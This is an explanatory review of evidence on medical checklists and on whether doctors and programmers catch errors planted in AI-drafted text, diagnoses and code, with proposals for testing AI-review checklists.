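Hospitals were testing checklists in patient care long before people used chatbots for diagnosis. In the larger studies, staff who had a list usually carried out more of its steps, but their patients did not always come to less harm. None of these lists was designed for checking AI output. They are still relevant because surgery is the usual precedent for clinical checklists, and because sceptics predict that people will tick boxes without looking.

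### Surgery

Surgical teams confirm the 19 items on the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm that everyone knows about any allergy, that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and that nobody has left a sponge or needle inside the patient.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Canada and Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 after. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The paper gives P values but no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation from the published rates, complications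 fell by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 5.3) and deaths by 0.7 points (0.2 to 1.2). The calculation treats patients' outcomes as independent, so the true intervals are probably wider.

The results for individual hospitals make it harder to say how the list worked. The researchers tracked six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. In one hospital, staff completed all six for 94.1% of patients before the list was introduced and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The fall can't have come from staff completing more of those steps. The new team briefings may have helped, though the researchers could not measure how often they took place. Staff may also have tried harder because they knew about the study, or the fall may have been partly chance.

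At another hospital, infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6% as the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. That hospital had by far the largest improvement, but complications also fell across the other seven, from about 10% to 7%.

Results in Ontario were much less encouraging. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

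The list may still have reduced deaths. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03), where a figure below 1 favours the list, so the data fit anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not the near-halving in the eight-hospital study. For complications, the abstract gives an odds ratio of 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03), but the body of the paper gives the lower limit as 0.80. The abstract is probably right, because such intervals are usually about symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

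Patients in Ontario also had less to gain from the checklist, since about 61% of the procedures were day surgery. But even in emergency operations, where the risk was much higher, the checklist made no significant difference to deaths.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. In its stepped-wedge design, five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in random order and three to four weeks apart. Comparing the specialties that had started with those still waiting helps to separate the checklist's effect from any general improvement over time.

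Complications fell from 19.9% of procedures to 12.4%. The abstract reports a fall to 11.5%, but that figure covers only the 2,263 procedures in which staff completed all three parts of the list, not the 820 in which they completed some or none of it. The two figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in those 820, also well below 19.9%, so something besides completing the list may have changed. For example, the share of orthopaedic patients rose from 33% to 55%. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, timing and several other factors, and the effect remained. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance.

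The Norwegian trial is the best evidence here that the surgical checklist itself prevents complications, although it randomised only five specialties. Most of the other evidence is weaker. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies from 2009 to 2021, none of which was randomised.

Crisis checklists instead remind a team what to do after something has gone wrong. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues had operating-room teams manage staged emergencies with and without these checklists. The teams missed fewer critical steps when they had them. The patients were simulated, so the trial could not show whether the checklists improved survival.

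### Intensive care and childbirth

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes the best-known success, a programme in 103 Michigan intensive care units to prevent infections from central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein near the heart. The programme promoted five practices, including washing hands and cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of central line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

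The paper also reports that the median rate fell from 2.7 to zero. A typical unit had only about two infections per quarter to begin with, and a median of zero means that at least half the units had none in that quarter, though others may still have had some. Another weakness is that 48 of the 103 units provided no figures from before the programme. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the fall was at least as large in the 53 units with continuous data.

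Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues ran a more rigorous trial in Brazil in 2014, reported in *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention with Daily Round Checklists*. They randomised 118 intensive care units to usual care or to a programme covering 11 aspects of treatment. In the programme, staff went through a checklist and set goals on the daily round, and someone later prompted the doctors to follow up. In the checklist units 32.9% of patients died, compared with 34.8% with usual care, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were and how each unit had performed before.

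Staff in the checklist units did change some practices. For example, they avoided heavy sedation more often and used central lines and urinary catheters less. But only six of 20 secondary outcomes improved, and infections from central lines were not among them.

*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a far larger trial, BetterBirth, which randomised 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh in matched pairs. In half of them, coaches spent eight months helping birth attendants use a checklist of 28 practices. After two months, attendants in the coached facilities carried out 73% of the 18 practices that observers measured, compared with 42% in the other facilities. But about the same share of births ended in death or serious illness for the mother or baby in the coached facilities (15.1%) as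 in the others (15.3%).

| Study | Comparison | Size | Outcome | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 7,688 patients | Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% (no interval in the paper) |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 215,711 procedures | Deaths | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Random order of introduction, 5 specialties | 5,295 procedures | Complications | 7.5 points lower (5.5 to 9.5) |
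| Pronovost and colleagues | Before and after, 103 units | 375,757 catheter-days | Bloodstream infections | Rate ratio 0.34 (0.23 to 0.50) at 16–18 months |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | Randomised, 118 units | 6,761 patients | Deaths | Odds ratio 1.02 (0.82 to 1.26) |
| Semrau and colleagues | Randomised, 120 facilities | 157,145 births | Death or serious illness | Risk ratio 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18) |

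### Why the results differ

Part of the answer is that a before-and-after study cannot separate the checklist's effect from anything else that changed in the meantime, including any extra care people take when they know they are being watched. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem, and found that having an observer in the room did not change the result. But everyone still knew that their hospital had joined a WHO safety programme.

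Selective publication could also make checklists look more effective than they are. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after they introduced the checklist, and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied only itself, six would have found a significant improvement, and Urbach and colleagues point out that journals are more likely to publish such results.

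Study design can't be the whole explanation, though. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison but found little effect, while the Norwegian study was randomised and found a large one.

Another reason is that the successful programmes changed much more than the paperwork. In Michigan, hospitals put the supplies for inserting a central line on one cart, and except in an emergency, staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step. Teams discussed daily whether each patient still needed the line and regularly saw their own infection figures. The researchers had also asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, and six weeks later 56 of the 67 hospitals stocked it. Pronovost and colleagues did not try to measure each part's contribution, so the effect of the checklist alone is unknown.

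In the eight-hospital surgical study, three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. A checklist might prompt such a change, but once the change is made, patients benefit even when nobody reads the list. Ontario required no formal team training, but nearly all its hospitals offered some education about the list, so a lack of instruction does not fully explain Ontario's results.

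Extra support doesn't guarantee success either. The Brazilian trial added goals and prompts to its checklist, and the Indian trial added coaches. In a comment on the Brazilian trial, AHRQ PSNet (2017), the US government's patient-safety site, concludes that successful programmes depend on many factors besides the checklist. The Hospitalist adds that the Brazilian units had only six months to change their care and had limited success in doing so.

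Records can also overstate how often people use a checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using theirs in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Urbach and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. If practice in Ontario was closer to the Dutch figure, the study measured the effect of requiring a checklist more than the effect of using one.

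Patients with completed checklists may do better partly because they were in less danger to begin with. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, and patients with no checklist did worse than patients had before its introduction. But a team rushing to save someone's life may skip the checklist. As Urbach and colleagues say, this probably explains much of the apparent harm from an incomplete checklist, and it could make a complete one look more effective than it is.

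Checklist use can also decline after coaching ends. In the Indian trial, attendants used the checklist at admission in 56.8% of observed births after two months of coaching, but in 17.4% four months after the coaches had left. Some of the improvement in practice lasted, since attendants were still carrying out 62% of the measured practices, against 44% in the comparison facilities.

Finally, a checklist can reveal a problem that staff cannot or do not fix. Birth attendants in the coached facilities measured blood pressure more often, but they did not give more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. The programme gave them no clinical training and no supplies except copies of the checklist. Semrau and colleagues suggest that gaps in skills, medicines and care for complicated cases may have limited its effect. Consistent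 with this, a later analysis, *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020), found that more frequent coaching was associated with better adherence, but not with better health.

A simple calculation shows how a large change in behaviour can produce a small change in harm. Suppose the listed practices prevent a share e of the harm in births where attendants carry them out, and that attendants do so in a share a₀ of births without coaching and a₁ with it. The ratio of harm with coaching to harm without it is then

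$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{1 - e\,a_1}{1 - e\,a_0}$$

If e is 30%, an invented value, the ratio is about 0.89 with the trial's two-month figures of 42% and 73%, and about 0.94 with the twelve-month figures of 44% and 62%. Both ratios are within the trial's interval of 0.83 to 1.18, so the coaching might have prevented some deaths and illness without the trial detecting the effect. To achieve the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for, the practices would have had to prevent about 40% of all the harm, even at the two-month level of adherence.

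Checklists seem to improve paperwork more easily than care. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes an emergency department that introduced a checklist for urinary catheters. The share of patients with a doctor's order for the catheter rose from 43% to 63%, but the rise in appropriate use of catheters was not significant. The reviewers considered the study to be at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence. Still, a hospital that audits its AI checklist by counting signatures could easily see better paperwork without a clear improvement in care.

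### Diagnosis and double-checking

Two other kinds of check are more like reviewing an AI draft, because the reviewer has to find a mistake in a conclusion or a calculation.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer and colleagues gave medical students a list of possible diagnoses for each patient's main complaint. The list helped only when it included the right diagnosis. This suggests that a hospital should base its checklist for AI text on the errors its own software makes. A list written for last year's software might include errors the current version no longer makes and omit new ones.

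Double-checking medicines is even closer to reviewing an AI draft, because the second person compares a drug and dose with an order, much as a doctor would compare a draft with the medication record. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), nurses working in pairs were more likely to notice planted errors if they had to double-check. But most of the pairs who double-checked missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Nurses had to redo the calculation to find that error, whereas they could spot another planted error, a wrong vial, by reading the label.

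On real wards, the second check is often not independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital and found that the second nurse almost always knew the first nurse's answer before checking it. Where hospital rules required a double-check, doing one was not clearly linked to fewer errors. The study was observational, so it can't rule out a benefit, but it supports the engineers' advice to write down the second result before looking at the first.

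A doctor reviewing an AI draft is in the second nurse's position, since she sees the software's dose before she looks anything up. She can regain some independence by noting the dose in the medication record before she reads the draft. This would be tedious for a discharge summary with 12 drugs, so a hospital might ask for it only with the most dangerous ones, such as blood thinners and insulin.

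### What carries over to checking AI text

Most items on a surgical checklist prompt an action that the team already knows how to take, such as giving antibiotics to a patient who hasn't had them. An AI checklist mostly prompts the doctor to inspect the AI's draft, which helps only if the draft contains an error and the doctor notices it.

A checklist item helps more often when the error it targets is common. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients needing antibiotics who got them properly rose from 56% before the checklist to 83% afterwards, so roughly one patient in four got better care on that point. By contrast, suppose that an AI tool leaves the patient's allergy out of two discharge summaries in every 100. The doctor has to check all 100 to find those two. If she checks 60% of them carefully and notices 90% of the omissions in those, she will correct about one of the two.

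The sceptics' concern about attention is therefore stronger for AI checklists than for surgical ones. When a nurse reads out the antibiotic item before surgery, the answer is often "not yet", which reminds everyone why the item is there. But a doctor comparing allergies for an AI checklist could go for weeks without finding a mistake.

One item on the surgical list, the sponge count, works like an AI check. The team compares the number of sponges used with the number recovered, and a mismatch reveals an error that nobody knew about. The count is easy to carry out because the item specifies what to compare and what counts as a discrepancy. Haynes and colleagues found that teams completed it for 94.6% of patients after hospitals introduced the list, up from 84.6%. They did not report how many missing sponges it found, so their study doesn't show how well even this item detects errors.

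A checklist item such as "For each drug on the discharge medication list, find it in the draft" is much like a sponge count, so the surgical evidence gives some reason to expect that doctors would do this check more often with a list than without one. The evidence gives very little reason to expect any effect from "check that the summary is accurate", which is not like a sponge count.

It also matters whether people complete a checklist together. Surgical teams go through theirs aloud, so colleagues can notice if someone answers without looking, while a doctor usually checks a discharge summary alone at a screen. Hospitals can't assemble a team for every document, but a pharmacist or nurse could read the riskiest items aloud with the doctor.

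Doctors also need to be able to act on what they find. In the pneumonia example, catching the invented ECG result helps the patient only if someone then does the ECG. If the hospital is trying to discharge her within the hour and no technician is free, the checklist may not help her, as with the blood pressure readings in Uttar Pradesh.

These studies provide moderate evidence that specific instructions change what people do, and much weaker evidence that patients are safer as a result. All of the studies are from medicine. An engineer's recalculation of a bending moment is closer to an independent double-check than to a surgical pause, so we can infer little from the surgical results about how well it would work.

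A direct test of an AI checklist would make most of these analogies unnecessary, and it need not be very large. Researchers could plant known errors in draft summaries and randomly assign doctors either a list of comparisons to make or the instruction "review the draft". To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, they would need about 170 planted errors in each group, and somewhat more if each doctor reviewed several. They should also count the correct statements that doctors wrongly changed and time each review.

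Some planted errors should be ones the list doesn't cover, in case doctors with a list stop looking for anything else. The trial should also run for several months, because a first-week test would measure the list when it is new, and most of the attendants in Uttar Pradesh had stopped using theirs at admission within a year.

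## Whether professionals notice errors in fluent AI output

Researchers have planted errors in AI output, or deliberately made the AI's advice wrong, to measure how often people notice. These experiments didn't test checklists, but the participants mostly checked in whatever way they liked, so the results indicate the baseline that a checklist has to improve on.

### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

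PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors, including harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the error.

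On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and the average was also about 13, so the low detection rate wasn't due to one error being much harder to catch than the others.

In a survey, 90% of these doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use, although four of the 18 drafts were wrong. A doctor who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to rate the software lower for it, so a hospital can't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether its review catches errors. The study was small, though, and it counted corrections, so a doctor who saw an error but thought it too minor to fix would have been counted as missing it.

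In ordinary practice, staff can also leave a draft unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of the AI drafts they received between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so unused drafts don't necessarily mean that staff spotted errors.

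Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that drew on 146,000 portal conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own, which gives a busy doctor a reason to leave a doubtful sentence unchanged.

### Wrong diagnoses given to AI-trained doctors

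*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) reports the best-known trial of wrong advice from a chatbot. The trial recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant,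 and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three doctors marked the responses without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the recommended next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference in the preprint (95% confidence interval) |
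|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still received sound advice in half of its cases. If those doctors matched the first group on the three sound cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones, or 23 points lower. The same calculation for the first-choice diagnosis also gives about 62%.

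*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors can't have misled the others, so the effect on doctors who did read them was probably larger than the average for the whole group. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if some answers followed the wrong advice and others didn't.

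### The dispute over the trial

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because both groups received it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or might have lost 30.

The study also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference is hard to interpret. It combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit the other group got from correct advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 73% on these cases, the errors left doctors no worse off than having no chatbot, and the whole difference came from the benefit of correct advice. Doctors without GPT-4 had a median score of 74% in the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, but they were American doctors working on different cases, so their score can't be used as the missing baseline.

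The missing group matters for anyone deciding whether to allow the tool. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and suppose doctors respond to each wrong recommendation as they did in the trial. Their average score is then roughly

$$S(p) = 84.9 - 23.2\,p$$

With p at one half, this gives the trial's result of 73.3%. If doctors would score 80% alone (an invented figure), access to the advice would raise their average score as long as the advice was wrong in fewer than about 21% of cases. If they would score 84% alone, the limit would be about 4%. A hospital would have to test doctors without AI to know which situation it is in, and even then the average wouldn't show how dangerous each mistake was.

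Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who advocate calibrated reliance, object in NEJM AI that wrong advice from a person misleads doctors in the same way. If so, the trial measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general, and "automation bias" may be the wrong name for it. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name.

The objection is a good one about the cause, but it doesn't make review any safer. Accepting a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whether the doctor trusted it because it came from a computer or because it was well written. The cause matters more when a hospital chooses a remedy, because warning doctors about computers won't address the problem if they trust bad advice from colleagues just as readily. AI advice can also affect more patients, since a doctor might ask a colleague about a few patients a week but get AI advice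 on all of them.

The trial was small as well. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, while the registry entry and the results have 44. The gap would matter if the other six had joined a group before they dropped out. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes more generally that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair. The trial is good evidence that trained doctors can follow wrong advice from a chatbot, but it doesn't reliably show how much worse they do than doctors without a chatbot.

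### Wrong advice without a chatbot

Doctors followed wrong advice from automated systems before chatbots offered any. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. It also includes a study in which readers made omission errors, doing much worse when the AI had missed a cancer. These readers were judging images, so a chatbot's fluent prose can't be the only reason people accept a wrong answer.

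In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would correct an AI's mistakes if they could see them. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, each labelled as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. The labels were attributed to "an AI", but no language model was used. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

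The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment (105 doctors) | Second experiment (118 doctors) |
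|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating of the drug for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Their attitudes to AI, measured in the first experiment, made no clear difference. The same researchers had found this pattern among members of the public in two earlier experiments, so medical training gave no obvious protection.

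Some of this deference was reasonable, because the doctors had no knowledge of the disease to check the label against and weren't told whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible. The doctors also had limited evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "lowly sensitive" ones. Equal recovery rates in groups of that size can't rule out a modest difference, so a doctor who began by trusting the labels might reasonably have kept some of that trust.

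That doesn't justify the ratings of the useless drug. The average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have judged the drug by how often treated patients got better, without considering how often untreated patients did. Doctors who review AI text could make a similar mistake if they judge the software by the drafts that turned out well.

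### Doctors who were harder to mislead

In a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, experienced doctors mostly resisted wrong advice from AI. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, assessed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department, gives the main results. A language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The primary care doctors' accuracy held steady, even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation.

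Medical students, who had studied the subject but had much less practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors. The lead author, Xuhai Xu, suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what she knows, while a novice may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Xu's suggestion fits how many doctors say they check chatbots, but it is less reassuring about facts specific to one patient, such as a dose.

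The doctors deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, and most of all when it came with a language model's explanation. Steady average accuracy can therefore hide a weakness that depends on whether doctors see the suggestion first. It is hard to say why these doctors did better than those in Pakistan, because the tasks, the doctors' experience and the errors all differed.

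A trial in working clinics also found no sign that doctors copied the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot built on an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report before seeing the patient, and their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 for patients who hadn't used the chatbot.

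If the specialists had been copying the reports, their notes on these patients should have looked different from their other notes. Tao and colleagues used a classifier to try to tell the two sets apart, and it did about as well as guessing. They call this "compelling evidence" that specialists weren't adopting the AI's content directly. They also found no significant difference in any of the five parts of the notes they compared, including diagnosis and treatment.

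The trial makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about errors. Nobody planted errors in the AI's reports, so the trial leaves open whether the specialists would have caught one. In a sample of 576 cases, the report and the specialist's note disagreed only 2.8% to 5.7% of the time, depending on the part of the note. In the rest, they agreed or the specialist had left that part blank. When a report is right, a doctor who copies it and a doctor who thinks the case through will write much the same note. If a few reports were wrong, the specialists could have accepted all of them without noticeably changing the overall pattern. The specialists did pay attention to the AI's opinion, since 63 of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions listed its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features.

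### Programmers checking an agent's code

Some of the most detailed evidence for engineering comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use an AI coding agent, which writes code directly into the file. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and all reported at least basic skill in Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced, so they were not a sample of professional engineers.

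Each person completed six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Everyone had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

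Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 (39%) that did not. Beginners fixed 17% of these and advanced programmers 57%, although both groups were small. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Success also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so any single detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

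In 34 of the 43 failures, participants who missed a defect rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a similar finding about programmers in general from Kaufman and colleagues' *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). A supervisor would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

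Few of the failures came from not checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the supplied checks, but the extra work often couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, and the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Doubling the span of the 6 m beam was a similarly uninformative test.

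*Looks Fine to Me* traces how far each person got, which shows where the 43 failures happened.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

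A checklist item naming the right requirement might have helped with the first 34, but it would have done much less for the last nine, where participants already had the evidence in front of them. Participants could also reread the requirements at any time by reopening the full brief. An instruction to write one test for each requirement would have made them go through the brief line by line, though nobody tried this in the experiment.

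Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. More of their checks addressed the task's requirements, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Still, the result is more hopeful than that of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, where feedback didn't weaken the doctors' belief in the labels. The programmers learned directly that a solution they had approved was wrong, while the doctors had to work it out from a pattern across 60 patients.

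Seeing a visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits the theory that people relax when automation appears to be working.

The results from these Python tasks apply only roughly to structural engineering. Code can fail visibly within seconds, and in this experiment visible failures most reliably prompted participants to look closer. A wrong bending moment in a calculation gives no such warning. However, a licensed engineer checking a beam has more training than most of these participants and much more at stake.

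### When errors are rarer than in the experiments

Planted errors were far more common in these studies than serious errors seem to be in practice.

| Study | What people reviewed | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies to patients | 4 of 18 replies |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o's advice, with errors added for one group | 3 of 6 cases in that group |
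| Vinas and colleagues | Simulated AI labels | Labels carried no information |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code from an AI agent | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silently |

By comparison, doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 5.3% of their AI-drafted notes in the top two grades of harm. Research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the detection rate in a clinic could be lower than one in three.

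Other differences suggest that professionals may notice more errors in practice than in experiments. Participants know that nobody will get hurt in an experiment. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work mattered. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment in which doctors received diagnostic advice on eight cases, likewise warns that its web-based test couldn't fully reproduce the risk of a real decision. A doctor reviewing a note on her own patient may also remember the consultation, which no participant could do with an invented case. Nobody has established which set of effects is larger, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its own rates match the experimental ones.

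A low detection rate can also make doctors think the software is more accurate than it is. Suppose that five of every 100 drafts contain a serious error and that doctors catch a third of them. A doctor who reviews 100 drafts will find between one and two serious errors on average. If she never hears about the others, she will think the software makes a serious error in about one draft in 60, when the true figure is one in 20, and she will have a reason to check less carefully.

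A hospital could estimate its own detection rate by auditing signed notes, but this is slow because errors are rare. If 2% of drafts contained a serious error, a second reader would have to compare about 500 signed notes with their original drafts to find ten. If doctors had corrected five of the ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take nearly 5,000 notes. Planting 100 errors in test drafts would require much less reading, but it would measure how doctors perform when errors are more common than usual.

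## Which changes to a check help people reject wrong output

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, nothing on the screen showed which three of the six recommendations were flawed. A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a signal meant to distinguish flawed recommendations from sound ones.

### A traffic light for each answer

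Seventy-two doctors with training in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, intended to give them realistic expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Reviewers who didn't know each doctor's group marked the answers against an expert rubric. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

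The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Averaging can hide a very low score. If two models rate a recommendation at 90 and the third rates it at zero, the average is 60, the same as if all three had rated it at 60. A hospital that copied the design might do better to show the lowest score as well.

Only half of the cases contained an error, so if the nudge made no difference to the sound cases, it must have added about 15 points on the flawed ones. But a green light may also have encouraged doctors to accept good advice they would otherwise have doubted, and the overall score doesn't separate the two effects. Either would improve calibrated reliance.

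The rating in the trial gave doctors new information about each answer, so they knew where to look. A reminder to check is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the trial doesn't show that reminders work. The benchmark figure also applied equally to all six cases, so the rating probably accounts for most of the effect. To find out, researchers would need one group with only the benchmark figure and another with only a reminder.

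The study also used planted errors, which may have made the light look more useful than it would be in a clinic. If a researcher replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one, other models have a good chance of getting the case right and rating the wrong answer low. But the cases ChatGPT gets wrong by itself are often hard or misleading, so other models may well make the same mistake and rate the answer highly.

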